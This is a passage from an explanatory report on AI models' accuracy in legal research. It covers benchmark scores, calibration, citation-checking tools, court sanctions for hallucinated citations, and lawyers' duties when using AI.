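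Each model works as an agent with five tools, which let it search the web, search court opinions on CourtListener, open web pages, look up passages in its saved documents, and submit its answer. It has up to three hours for each question.

#### The all-pass score

For each question, the attorneys wrote a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet, 9.4 on average and up to 31. The all-pass score is the share of questions on which the answer meets every criterion and its sources are all valid, so one invalid link fails the whole answer. The partial-credit score is the share of available points that the answers earned.

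Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered all 413 questions, once with the tools and once in a single reply from memory. The table gives the results for five of them, in percent.

| Model | All-pass from memory | All-pass with tools | Partial credit from memory | Partial credit with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 83.4 |
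| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 38.5 | 58.0 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 20.8 | 60.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.2 | 12.6 | 42.6 | 68.0 |

The weakest model with tools beat the strongest model without them. This is strong evidence for using search, though part of the gap may come from an agent's ability to work in many steps, which a single reply does not allow. The models also remembered a good deal of law. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63% of the points from memory when partial credit was given, but it seldom got everything right.

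More searching did not reliably help. Per question, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5%. On the trailer question, Kimi made 174 calls and met every criterion but failed because it cited no authority. Claude cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one criterion.

#### How small errors compound

Under all-pass scoring, which Harvey's benchmark uses, a model must meet every criterion to pass a question, so small error rates compound. The table shows a model's chance, in percent, of passing a question with a short, average or long list of criteria, assuming its errors are independent.

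| Chance of meeting each criterion | 6 criteria | 9.4 criteria | 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 53 | 37 | 25 |
| 95 | 74 | 62 | 51 |
| 99 | 94 | 91 | 88 |

A model that is right on nine points out of ten would therefore fail most questions of average length. In the actual results, the thirteen models together passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more.

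A failed answer may still be useful, but many of the failures were serious. About 41% of failed answers missed at least one of the criteria that the attorneys weighted most heavily, such as the main legal conclusion. Others left out a required statute or a controlling case. On 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every criterion but failed because of a bad source.

#### Checks on the automated grader

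GPT-5.4 graded all the answers, so the scores depend on how accurately it grades. To check this, three attorneys and three candidate models each applied 341 criteria to 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria. It wrongly passed 5.6% and wrongly failed 7.0%, so it was slightly too strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the attorneys equally often, but its mistakes were mostly wrong failures. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because one wrongly failed criterion makes the whole answer fail.

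Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the grader did better than the attorneys, whose agreement rate was 83.4%. That comparison is doubtful because they describe the 83.4% as agreement with the majority in the text but as agreement between pairs of attorneys in the table. If the table is right, the average attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, partly because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority.

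GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on whether a whole answer passed for 86.7% of the 45 answers, close to the attorneys' own agreement rate of 87.9%. It is therefore a good enough grader to compare models whose scores are far apart, but it will misjudge some individual answers.

#### Scores in November 2026

Vals AI also keeps a public ranking based on 208 unpublished questions from the benchmark. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.77%, according to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Three models tied for second with 55.29%, one question fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on this subset, close to its 42.9% on the full set. The best score on the subset has thus risen by about 12 points since that model's release, but the best agents still fail more than four questions in ten.

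More expensive or newer models did not always score higher. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second, but Muse Spark cost $0.59 and took about five minutes per question, while Claude cost $23.06 and took almost an hour. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.08%. The ranking does not include scores for models answering without search, so it does not show whether newer models depend less on it.

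### Why health law scored best and family law worst

On the full set, the thirteen models passed 44.2% of the health law questions and 14.9% of the family law questions. The 208-question ranking, which averages over many more models, shows a similar gap, with 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law. This only partly confirms the first result, because those 208 questions are about half of the full set.

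Few lawyers practise health law, whereas divorce is familiar to nearly everyone. A model with search can still handle a subject that is unfamiliar to people. Administrative and regulatory law came second on the benchmark, with 32.2%, although it was among the weakest areas when models answered from memory in Colombia and Taiwan.

The form of the law may explain this. Health law consists largely of detailed regulations that agencies publish online, so an agent that finds the right section has most of the answer. Family law, by contrast, gives judges wide discretion, and the outcome often depends on how a state's courts have weighed similar facts. The models did somewhat better on questions about regulatory frameworks (31.0%) than on those that required applying earlier cases to new facts (23.3%).

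Family law is also mostly state law, but its low score on the benchmark does not show that models are worse at state law. Drozdov and colleagues do not report separate results for state and federal questions. They also do not report how many criteria the questions in each area had, and longer lists of criteria lower the score.

The samples are also small. The ranking has 30 health questions and 22 family questions, so a single family question changes a model's family law score by 4.5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's leading 45.5% on family law is 10 right answers. The gap between the two areas is too large and too consistent across models to be a grading accident, but another 22 family questions could give quite a different figure.

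The kind of difficulty affects accuracy more clearly than the subject does. Models passed 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting cases or the laws of different states, and 29.9% of the rest. Every model showed this gap, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the number of criteria and sources. Questions about whether a rule was still in force were no harder than average (28.7%). An agent with search can often find out that a rule has changed, but deciding which of two valid rules governs is harder. The Evanston tenant's question requires that decision because it involves both a state statute and a city ordinance.

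### What legal databases leave out

None of these tests has a category for local ordinances. Legal Research Bench covers federal and state law, and the form its agents use to list sources has a "federal or state" field for each one.

The collections have the same gap in local law. Magesh and colleagues report that the Westlaw tool they tested drew on cases, statutes, regulations and Westlaw's own notes, but they do not list ordinances among its sources. Peskoff and colleagues report that no central registry shows which publisher hosts each town's code, and no publisher offers a complete machine-readable index of the codes it hosts. A company that wants to add local law to its search therefore has to find the codes place by place.

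Their own collection, LOCUS, shows how a partial solution can mislead. For each county, the public version has only the county's own code or its largest city's, whichever is longer. Evanston is in Cook County, whose largest city is Chicago, so the public version cannot contain Evanston's code. A search tool built on it could give the tenant Chicago's deadline with a genuine citation. Peskoff and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not determine which law governs a question. The full collection is available to researchers on request.

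Coverage of court decisions also has gaps. CourtListener, which the agents in Legal Research Bench search, lacks many of the rulings that have only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Liu and colleagues found that missing texts and page numbers limited even their best agents for checking citations in legal briefs. Without page numbers, a tool cannot confirm a pinpoint citation to a printed volume. Liu and colleagues point out that people who cannot afford a subscription face the same obstacle.

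The open web has more local law than most databases, but it mixes official texts with summaries and advertising. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a blog post, a dissent, an agency FAQ and a controlling statute cannot support the same kind of claim. A link to a property manager's blog may be real, relevant and accurate about Chicago but be no authority for a claim about Evanston.

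A vendor should be able to answer some specific questions about its collection:

- Which towns' codes does it contain, and when did it last update each one?
- Does it include unpublished orders and decisions of state trial courts?
- Does it keep repealed versions, and can a user search the law as of a past date?
- What does the tool do when it finds nothing?

### Matching the tool to the source

The best choice depends mainly on where the governing text is likely to be. The suggestions below are based on the tests and the gaps in the collections, but nobody has compared the three options on each type of source.

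| Governing law | Model alone | Web search | Legal database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading Supreme Court case | Reasonable for the general holding | Good for the text of the opinion | Best for how later courts have treated it |
| A state statute | Weak on figures and exceptions | Good if it reaches the legislature's own site | Best when court decisions have changed its meaning |
| A town ordinance | Poor | Usually the best start, through the town's site or its publisher | Good only if the collection includes that town |
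| An unpublished court order | Poor | Seldom finds it | Often the only source apart from the court's own files |
| A rule that changed last month | Not in its training text | Often the quickest to find it | Depends on the last update |

Someone with access to both web search and a legal database can search the web to find out whether a town has its own rule, then use the database to find court decisions that interpret it. If the two sources disagree, the most likely reasons are that one has an older version of the law or that the two texts come from different places. The dates and place names on the texts will often show which.

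For the tenant, who probably has no subscription, web search is the practical choice. The tenant should ask the tool to look for a City of Evanston ordinance before it considers state law, and to quote the section it relies on. If the tool returns only the Illinois statute, it may have missed a city ordinance, which the tenant can check for on Evanston's website.

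## Checking an answer

Whichever tool the Evanston tenant uses, someone still has to check the answer. Checking would take less time if a model's confidence showed which answers to doubt. That depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

### Measuring overconfidence

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

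calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − share right|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about deposit deadlines. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 50% confident in the other 40, of which 18 (45%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

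A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0, but it can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that is 10% confident in every answer and right 10% of the time has a calibration error of 0, though users can at least see from its low confidence that they should check every answer.

Dahl and colleagues measured how well the four models' confidence matched their accuracy in the 2023 tests. Because the companies did not disclose the internal probabilities of three models, the researchers asked each question ten more times, at a setting that lets answers vary, and used the share of replies that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. The calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate but worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its wrong answers were more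 likely to mislead.

Dahl and colleagues also report that calibration was poorer for lower courts, but their table supports this mainly on the question of which court decided a case. The models had almost no calibration error on that question for Supreme Court cases, because the citation reveals the court. On who wrote the opinion, the pattern was reversed, with GPT-4's calibration error at 0.45 for Supreme Court cases and 0.32 for district court cases. GPT-4 was also better calibrated for district court cases on whether a case exists and what its citation is.

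This is probably because a model with little knowledge of a case gives scattered answers, which this method treats as low confidence. GPT-4 was still far too confident about district courts. It named the right author at most 8% of the time, while the calibration error implies an average confidence of about 40%.

Researchers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's probabilities against questions whose answers they know. Rescaling cut GPT-4's error to 0.033 and Llama 2's to 0.035. Llama 2's error was low because its rescaled confidence never exceeded 30%, which is accurate but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Chatbot users cannot do this rescaling.

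### Asking the same question again

A user can still use the method behind those confidence figures by asking a question several times and seeing whether the answer changes. Curran and colleagues asked each of their questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney ten times and found that errors became rarer as the number of identical replies rose. The rank correlation was −0.891 for all errors and −0.939 for major ones, where −1 would mean that every increase in identical replies came with a lower error rate.

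These figures are probably stronger than they would be for single answers, because they appear to compare ten averages, one for each possible number of identical replies, which hides the variation among individual answers. The link was also weaker for GPT-4o (−0.596) than for Claude (−0.881) or Gemini (−0.929). The researchers counted only replies that matched word for word, at a setting meant to keep replies the same. An ordinary chatbot's wording will vary, so a user should compare the deadline and the cited section instead, starting a new chat each time so the model does not see its earlier answer.

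A changing answer can also mean that the question is close. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. An OpenAI model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments and changed the names. They then asked each of three models 20 times which side should win, using the settings that should make their replies most consistent. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not pick the same side all 20 times.

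| Model | Questions with unstable answers (%) | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4 | 46.4 |

OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, gave unstable answers to 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either. The answers differed in the weight they gave the same arguments, for example on whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary. If the tenant's model gives conflicting answers about whether a stain is normal wear, that probably reflects uncertainty about how a judge would rule, but conflicting answers about the number of days in the ordinance probably mean the model hasn't learned the number.

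### Why a consistent answer can be consistently wrong

The appeals cases also show that a consistent answer can be little evidence of how a court ruled. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost 90% of the questions, but it agreed with the court only slightly more than half the time. The court's decision is an imperfect answer key because the judges had split on these cases, and some of the case summaries may have favored one side.

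Asking a model the same question again produces another answer based on the same training. Suppose a model gives the Evanston deadline as 45 days 80% of the time and as 21 or 30 days otherwise. In ten tries, it has about a 97% chance of answering "45 days" at least six times. Repetition measures how consistent the model's answers are, but they can be consistently wrong if the model gives a well-known rule in place of a local one.

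A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues used Westlaw to check descriptions of court holdings that had passed Dahl and colleagues' contradiction test, and at most 37% were right. In Feng's test of Medicaid limits, models sometimes gave another state's figure both times.

Checking an answer with a second model helps only when the two models make different mistakes. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of the answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. On Curran and colleagues' everyday problems, all three models named the same law about 40% of the time and the same pinpoint provision only 8% of the time. If two models give different subsections, at least one is wrong, so this quick comparison can give a reader reason to check the statute.

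### When the right authority is missing

People researching niche law often need a model to report that it has found nothing. *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026, tested this with 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick which of five statements describes what that case decided. The study added a sixth option, "none of these", and for 1,670 passages it replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

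It compared six language models with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1 | 2.8 |
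| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5 | 1.8 |

Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected the correct holding about a quarter of the time. When no holding was right, the six language models still chose one 38% to 86% of the time.

Asking for a confidence rating did not solve the problem. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna also rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When it picked a holding even though none was right, its confidence averaged 91. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same passages.

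Checking a language model's answer against a decision model's worked better. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of passages and sent another 3.0% for unnecessary human review by answering "none" when the right holding was there. Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one cut wrong holdings to 9.4% and raised unnecessary reviews to 12.7%, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

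The combination removes 9.0 wrong citations per 100 passages and adds 9.7 reviews, so it is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. In legal work, a wrong citation is nearly always far worse than an unnecessary review.

The test probably overstates how well the models would do on niche law. Given only a case's citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so its training had already covered many of these cases. However, the study used small, inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, and larger ones might be better at judging when to abstain. It also tested only one way for an authority to be missing, and did not cover cases that had been overruled, came from another state or never existed.

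### Six checks, in order

None of these signals is reliable enough to replace checking. Starting with the quick checks saves time because they can make the rest unnecessary. For example, if a cited case doesn't exist, there is no need to check its page number.

1. Does the authority exist? Look up the citation on CourtListener, or the section on the website of the legislature or town. In a Nevada case, a self-represented litigant cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which matches no real decision.
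2. Is it the one named? A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Searching for the number alone would have turned up a real case.
3. Is it from the right place? The court or legislature must have power over the dispute, and no smaller place may have a rule of its own that governs instead. A genuine section of Chicago's code fails this check for the Evanston tenant.
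4. Is it in force for the relevant date? For a statute or ordinance, look for the effective date and the history of amendments. For a case, use a citator (a citation-tracking service) such as Shepard's.
5. Is the pinpoint citation right? Open the exact page or subsection. The answer for the Los Angeles tenant had the right deadline but the wrong subsection.
6. Does it support the claim? Read the passage with the text around it, and compare any quotation word for word. A defence lawyer in a defamation case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point that the decision does not contain.

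The last check, reading the cited law to see whether it supports the answer, takes longest and is the easiest to skip. The answer about the Sydney defendant cited a real subsection, and only someone who read it would learn that it was about parole. In Curran and colleagues' study, more than half of the answers contained an error, but only 0.5% cited a law that did not exist, so confirming that the law was real would have caught almost none of the errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 933 of which included a real authority cited for something it does not support.

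These checks apply to what an answer cites, so they won't reveal every omission. A cited state statute can pass them even if the answer leaves out an exception two sections later.

### How well software can do the checking

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether AI can do some of this checking. They sorted the false citations in real court filings into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a name that does not match the citation, a wrong pinpoint, a misquotation, and a misstatement of what the case decided. These correspond to checks 1, 2, 5 and 6. None covers law from the wrong jurisdiction or law no longer in force, so a tool could score perfectly on the benchmark and still approve an overruled case.

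The benchmark has 1,300 excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and planted errors in half of them. Some errors were subtle, such as misquotations in which a model replaced one or two words with synonyms ("resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs"). The other 300 are the descriptions of holdings that the researchers had checked on Westlaw.

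They then ran five models as agents with up to 30 steps to look up cases on CourtListener, search the web and search the text of an opinion. The table shows recall, the share of the errors found, as reported in the paper's first version (May 2026).

| Planted or existing error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100.0 | 90.3 | 96.8 |
| Name does not match | 97.1 | 85.3 | 94.1 |
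| Wrong pinpoint | 18.2 | 16.4 | 25.5 |
| Misquotation | 82.6 | 67.4 | 32.6 |
| Misstated content | 84.0 | 55.7 | 49.6 |

The stronger model, GPT-5, spent 46.6% of its steps searching inside opinions it had already opened, while the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, spent 16.4% of its steps that way and about half looking up citations. GPT-5 also wasted steps by repeating a failed search on many excerpts instead of concluding that the citation was false, and it reached the 30-step limit on more than a third of them.

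Overall, GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8% and an F1 of 60.5% in May. A revised version by Liu and colleagues reports a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. GPT-5 now found 52.8% of the wrong pinpoints and 95.2% of the misquotations, and its result for misstated content hardly changed, at 83.2%. Since recall rose while F1 fell, precision must have dropped. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives it:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

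The same formula gives 48% for the May figures, in line with the 47.6% that the paper states for that version.

At 41% precision, 59 of every 100 passages that the tool flags are sound, and a person has to read all 100 to find out which. The share of false alarms would be even higher in an ordinary document, because the benchmark has unusually many errors. About a quarter of its citations (1,107 of 4,499) contain one. At that error rate, the tool raises an estimated 0.4 false flags for every sound citation.

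In a document with 100 citations, seven of them wrong, the tool would raise about 43 flags. (The same researchers found a similar rate of false citations in drafts by GPT-5.1.) Six of the flags would be correct, and the tool would miss one error. Some flags would fall on the same citation, so a checker would reread fewer than 43. That is much less work than opening all 100, but a lawyer who is responsible for every citation still has to read the unflagged ones. The tool makes more sense as a second check, and it is good at that. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

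Long documents take more work to check. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps on excerpts that typically contain two citations, and the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### Why obscure authorities cost more to check

A reader can finish most of the checks on a leading case in a few minutes, because the full text is free and many later opinions repeat what it decided. An obscure case is harder to check at almost every step, starting with whether it exists. The benchmark's test set included 129 genuine citations that could not be found on CourtListener. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 often searched elsewhere and confirmed some of the rest that way (the paper gives the number as both 24 and 41). People can also wrongly accuse an opponent of inventing a case that is merely missing from a free website.

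Checks 4 and 5 depend even more on paid services. CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law, and free collections lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. Liu and colleagues cite a law library's estimate that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search. PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page.

These costs matter little to a large firm with a subscription. Self-represented litigants, who are the least likely to have a subscription, are also the most likely to draft with a chatbot. When they do not check its answers, the other side's lawyer and the judge's clerks have to, and the other side may be paying its lawyer by the hour.

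Part of this burden comes from how a country publishes its law. In Canada, CanLII, a non-profit funded by the legal profession, offers free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but an American court can't assume the check is that easy.

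### One obscure citation, checked

According to a brief in *Weatherford v. Nevada Rural Housing Authority*, a reasonable accommodation (a change to the usual rules that housing law can require for disabled people) must benefit the disabled and not merely the person who requests it. The brief cites *Alamar Ranch, LLC v. County of Boise*, 2010 WL 1727844, at *5, an April 27, 2010 decision of the federal district court in Idaho. A model might give this sort of answer on a niche point, and Liu and colleagues published the steps GPT-5 took to check it.

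GPT-5 found nothing on CourtListener under the case name or the Westlaw number, which it looked up three times. A web search turned up another order from the same lawsuit and a newspaper story about it. At step 20, GPT-5 searched for the words of the rule instead of the citation and found the decision on govinfo.gov, the federal government's free document site.

| Check | What the free sources show | Result |
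|---|---|---|
| It exists | The decision is on govinfo.gov | Passes |
| It is the one named | The parties, docket number and date match, though nothing free links the order to the Westlaw number | Passes, very probably |
| It is from the right place | It is a trial court's decision from Idaho, used in a Nevada dispute | Persuasive, but not binding |
| It is in force | A jury found against the county in December 2010, so the lawsuit continued after this order | Open |
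| The pinpoint is right | "*5" refers to Westlaw's page breaks, which the free copy does not show | Open |
| It supports the claim | The rule is there, in narrower words | Passes in part |

The third and fourth rows go beyond what GPT-5 checked, since the benchmark does not cover place or whether an order is still in force. With a citator, the checker could probably settle the fourth quickly. Without one, the checker would have to read the later entries in the court's file and search for newer decisions that mention the order.

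GPT-5 accepted the last point as an accurate paraphrase, but a careful lawyer might not. Under the order, the accommodation must not serve "merely the personal gain of a developer", but the brief has "requester" in place of "developer". A disabled tenant who asks for a change to their own home is in a different position from a developer who wants to build housing, and the wider wording could count against the tenant even though the order concerned a developer.

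A person without a subscription could still use the decision safely by citing its docket number and date, giving the page of the free copy in place of "*5", and keeping the word "developer". The order also cites an earlier case, *Sanghvi v. Claremont*, for the rule. That case would be the stronger authority if it passed the same six checks, because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers both Idaho and Nevada.

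## Deciding when to rely on an answer in legal practice

Not everyone makes these checks, and some of the resulting mistakes end up in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by an AI tool. The database, which *Commit or Abstain?* cites, held 2,203 matters in October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year. By November 23 the total had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

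### What the database counts and misses

Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12. Of these, 885 involved self-represented litigants, 587 involved lawyers, and the rest involved others, such as judges and expert witnesses. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

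The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly attributes the drop to better models and tools. Part of it is probably delay in finding cases, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 12 and Robert's article, but by Robert's count only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older.

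The database also has no denominator, since nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written text. The number is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, other than debt collection, filed this year in two California counties. Those signs are not proof, but even a much smaller share would mean that most filings with AI-written text never reach the database, perhaps because their citations are right or because nobody noticed the errors.

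Charlotin concludes, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be fair for invented cases, which an opponent can expose with one search. The conclusion is weaker for real authorities that do not support the claim they are cited for, because someone has to read them to notice the problem.

The database provides almost no information about niche law. It records the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but not how obscure the law was. Its entries tend to involve errors about court decisions, which appear in 47 of the 50 newest entries in a copy from early May 2026. An invented statute or other rule appears in one. Of the 46 American entries, 34 came from federal courts, 12 from state appeals or supreme courts, and none from state trial courts, where most people have their cases.

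The likely reason is that federal filings are much easier to search. PACER collects them in one place, while most cases are in state courts (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Many mistakes also never reach any court. For example, if an Evanston tenant relies on the wrong deadline but still gets the deposit back, the mistake will not appear in any database.

### Errors in state courts

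Some entries do involve state law. In *Payne v. State*, a criminal case that Georgia's Supreme Court decided in May 2026, Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on AI. The entry records two invented decisions and two misrepresented ones. The court threw out the trial judge's order, sent the case back and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. An error can pass from a lawyer's draft into a judge's ruling, where readers have more reason to trust it.

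*Ibach v. Stewart*, decided by Alabama's Supreme Court in April 2026, involved five invented decisions and three false quotations. The penalty was $17,200, and the court referred the lawyer to the bar. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that justices of West Virginia's highest court questioned a lawyer about "fabricated" syllabus points, the numbered statements in which that court sets out what it has decided. A general knowledge of American law does not cover this feature of state law.

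None of these records shows that the AI tool failed because the law was obscure. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations. That case doesn't show it either, because a lawyer who files unchecked citations in Massachusetts might do the same in California.

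Courts often warn self-represented litigants, but the consequences can be more serious. In *Nisland Asset Investment v. Gericke*, the Iowa Court of Appeals treated a self-represented litigant's issues as waived because the litigant had cited no valid authority for them. A person with a good argument under a little-known rule could lose it the same way.

How a lawyer responds once the error is discovered affects the penalty. Vaquill puts the median payment in American lawyer cases at $3,000 and the largest at $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In that case, someone had deleted the invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they were cited to support, which the federal court in Oregon called a coverup. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less.

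*Couvrette* is especially relevant to niche law. If the only support for a supposed local rule is an invented case, the rule itself is in doubt, and the lawyer has to find a real authority for it or withdraw the statement.

### What lawyers must do

Each American state sets its own rules of professional conduct, most of them based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). Three duties matter most here. Competence means having the knowledge and care that the work needs. Supervision means being responsible for the work of junior lawyers and assistants. Candour means not misleading the court about the law or the facts.

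In 2024, the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to Vaquill, the opinion requires managers to set clear policies on AI use, and the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. Given the evidence about niche law, a lawyer should check a model's unaided answer about a town ordinance much more thoroughly than its summary of a leading Supreme Court case.

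California went further in 2026. The governor signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the State Bar separately proposed amendments to the conduct rules. The amendments had gone through a second round of public comment by August, and *Commit or Abstain?* still described the candour amendment as a proposal in October.

| Duty | State Bar proposal | Senate Bill 574 |
|---|---|---|
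| Competence | Use professional judgement about what goes into an AI tool and what comes out, and verify authorities cited to clients as well as courts | Take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors |
| Supervision | Make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and instruct assistants on AI use | No delegating the practice of law to generative AI |
| Candour | Ensure that no authority cited to a court is invented, misstated or out of context | File no citation that a responsible attorney has not personally verified |

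The table draws on the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the official bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The last cell covers every citation, whether it came from AI, a colleague or an old brief, as the law firm Holland & Knight points out in Carolino (2026), *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*.

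An earlier version of the bill required attorneys to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but the final version drops "read and". Holland & Knight expects that reasonable verification may still include confirming that the authority is good law and supports the claim, although a lawyer could argue that confirming a case exists is now enough. The stricter interpretation is sensible for an obscure authority, because few other people will have read the case and caught a mistake.

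A memo on a security deposit in Evanston that correctly cites the Illinois statute would satisfy a rule about citations but give the client the wrong deadline, because Evanston has its own. That mistake falls under the duty of competence, so a lawyer also has to check whether the city or county has its own rule.

Models can also make mistakes unrelated to the legal authorities they cite. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points in a brief that the client did not need to give up, or left out strong arguments made in earlier filings. Hicks says that addressing these failures takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

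Confidentiality limits how much a lawyer can tell the tool. Senate Bill 574 restricts entering confidential, identifying and other non-public information into generative AI systems, and Holland & Knight thinks this may rule out some consumer chatbots. A lawyer can often describe a dispute by its place, dates and type of building without naming anyone. But the lawyer sometimes has to choose between leaving out a fact that could change the answer and using a tool with suitable protections.

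The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include a guideline on diligence and verification. In the court records, Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 American lawyer entries that name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. The lesson for a supervisor is to write a policy about checking instead of a list of forbidden tools.

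### People without a lawyer

Dahl and colleagues argue that the risks are highest for the people who stand to benefit most, those without a lawyer or access to legal research. The weaknesses their study found matter more to these people because their disputes usually end up in the lower courts, they are more likely to start from a false premise, and they cannot easily check a confident answer.

Newer models still accept some false premises and can give wrong answers with high confidence. Liu and colleagues report that courts have also remarked on the risk. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone*, for example, the Colorado Court of Appeals recognised that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases.

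*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without a lawyer describe their problems in everyday words or repeat popular misconceptions, which may lead language models to hallucinate more. The paper offers this as a plausible assumption and does not measure it.

#### The alternative is often no help

The best reply to Dahl and colleagues is that people who cannot afford a lawyer can't choose one over a chatbot. Hicks writes that people representing themselves often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. A bankruptcy court in North Carolina recognised in *In re Bryant* that these litigants could gain the most from AI. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that deposit deadlines exist has made progress, even if the chatbot gives the wrong number of days.

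The case for relying on a model's answer is strong when a wrong answer would do little harm and the person can correct it later. It is weaker when an error would have irreversible consequences, such as a missed appeal deadline. A person with no answer may at least go to the court's help desk, which a confident wrong answer may keep them from doing.

#### Human researchers also make mistakes

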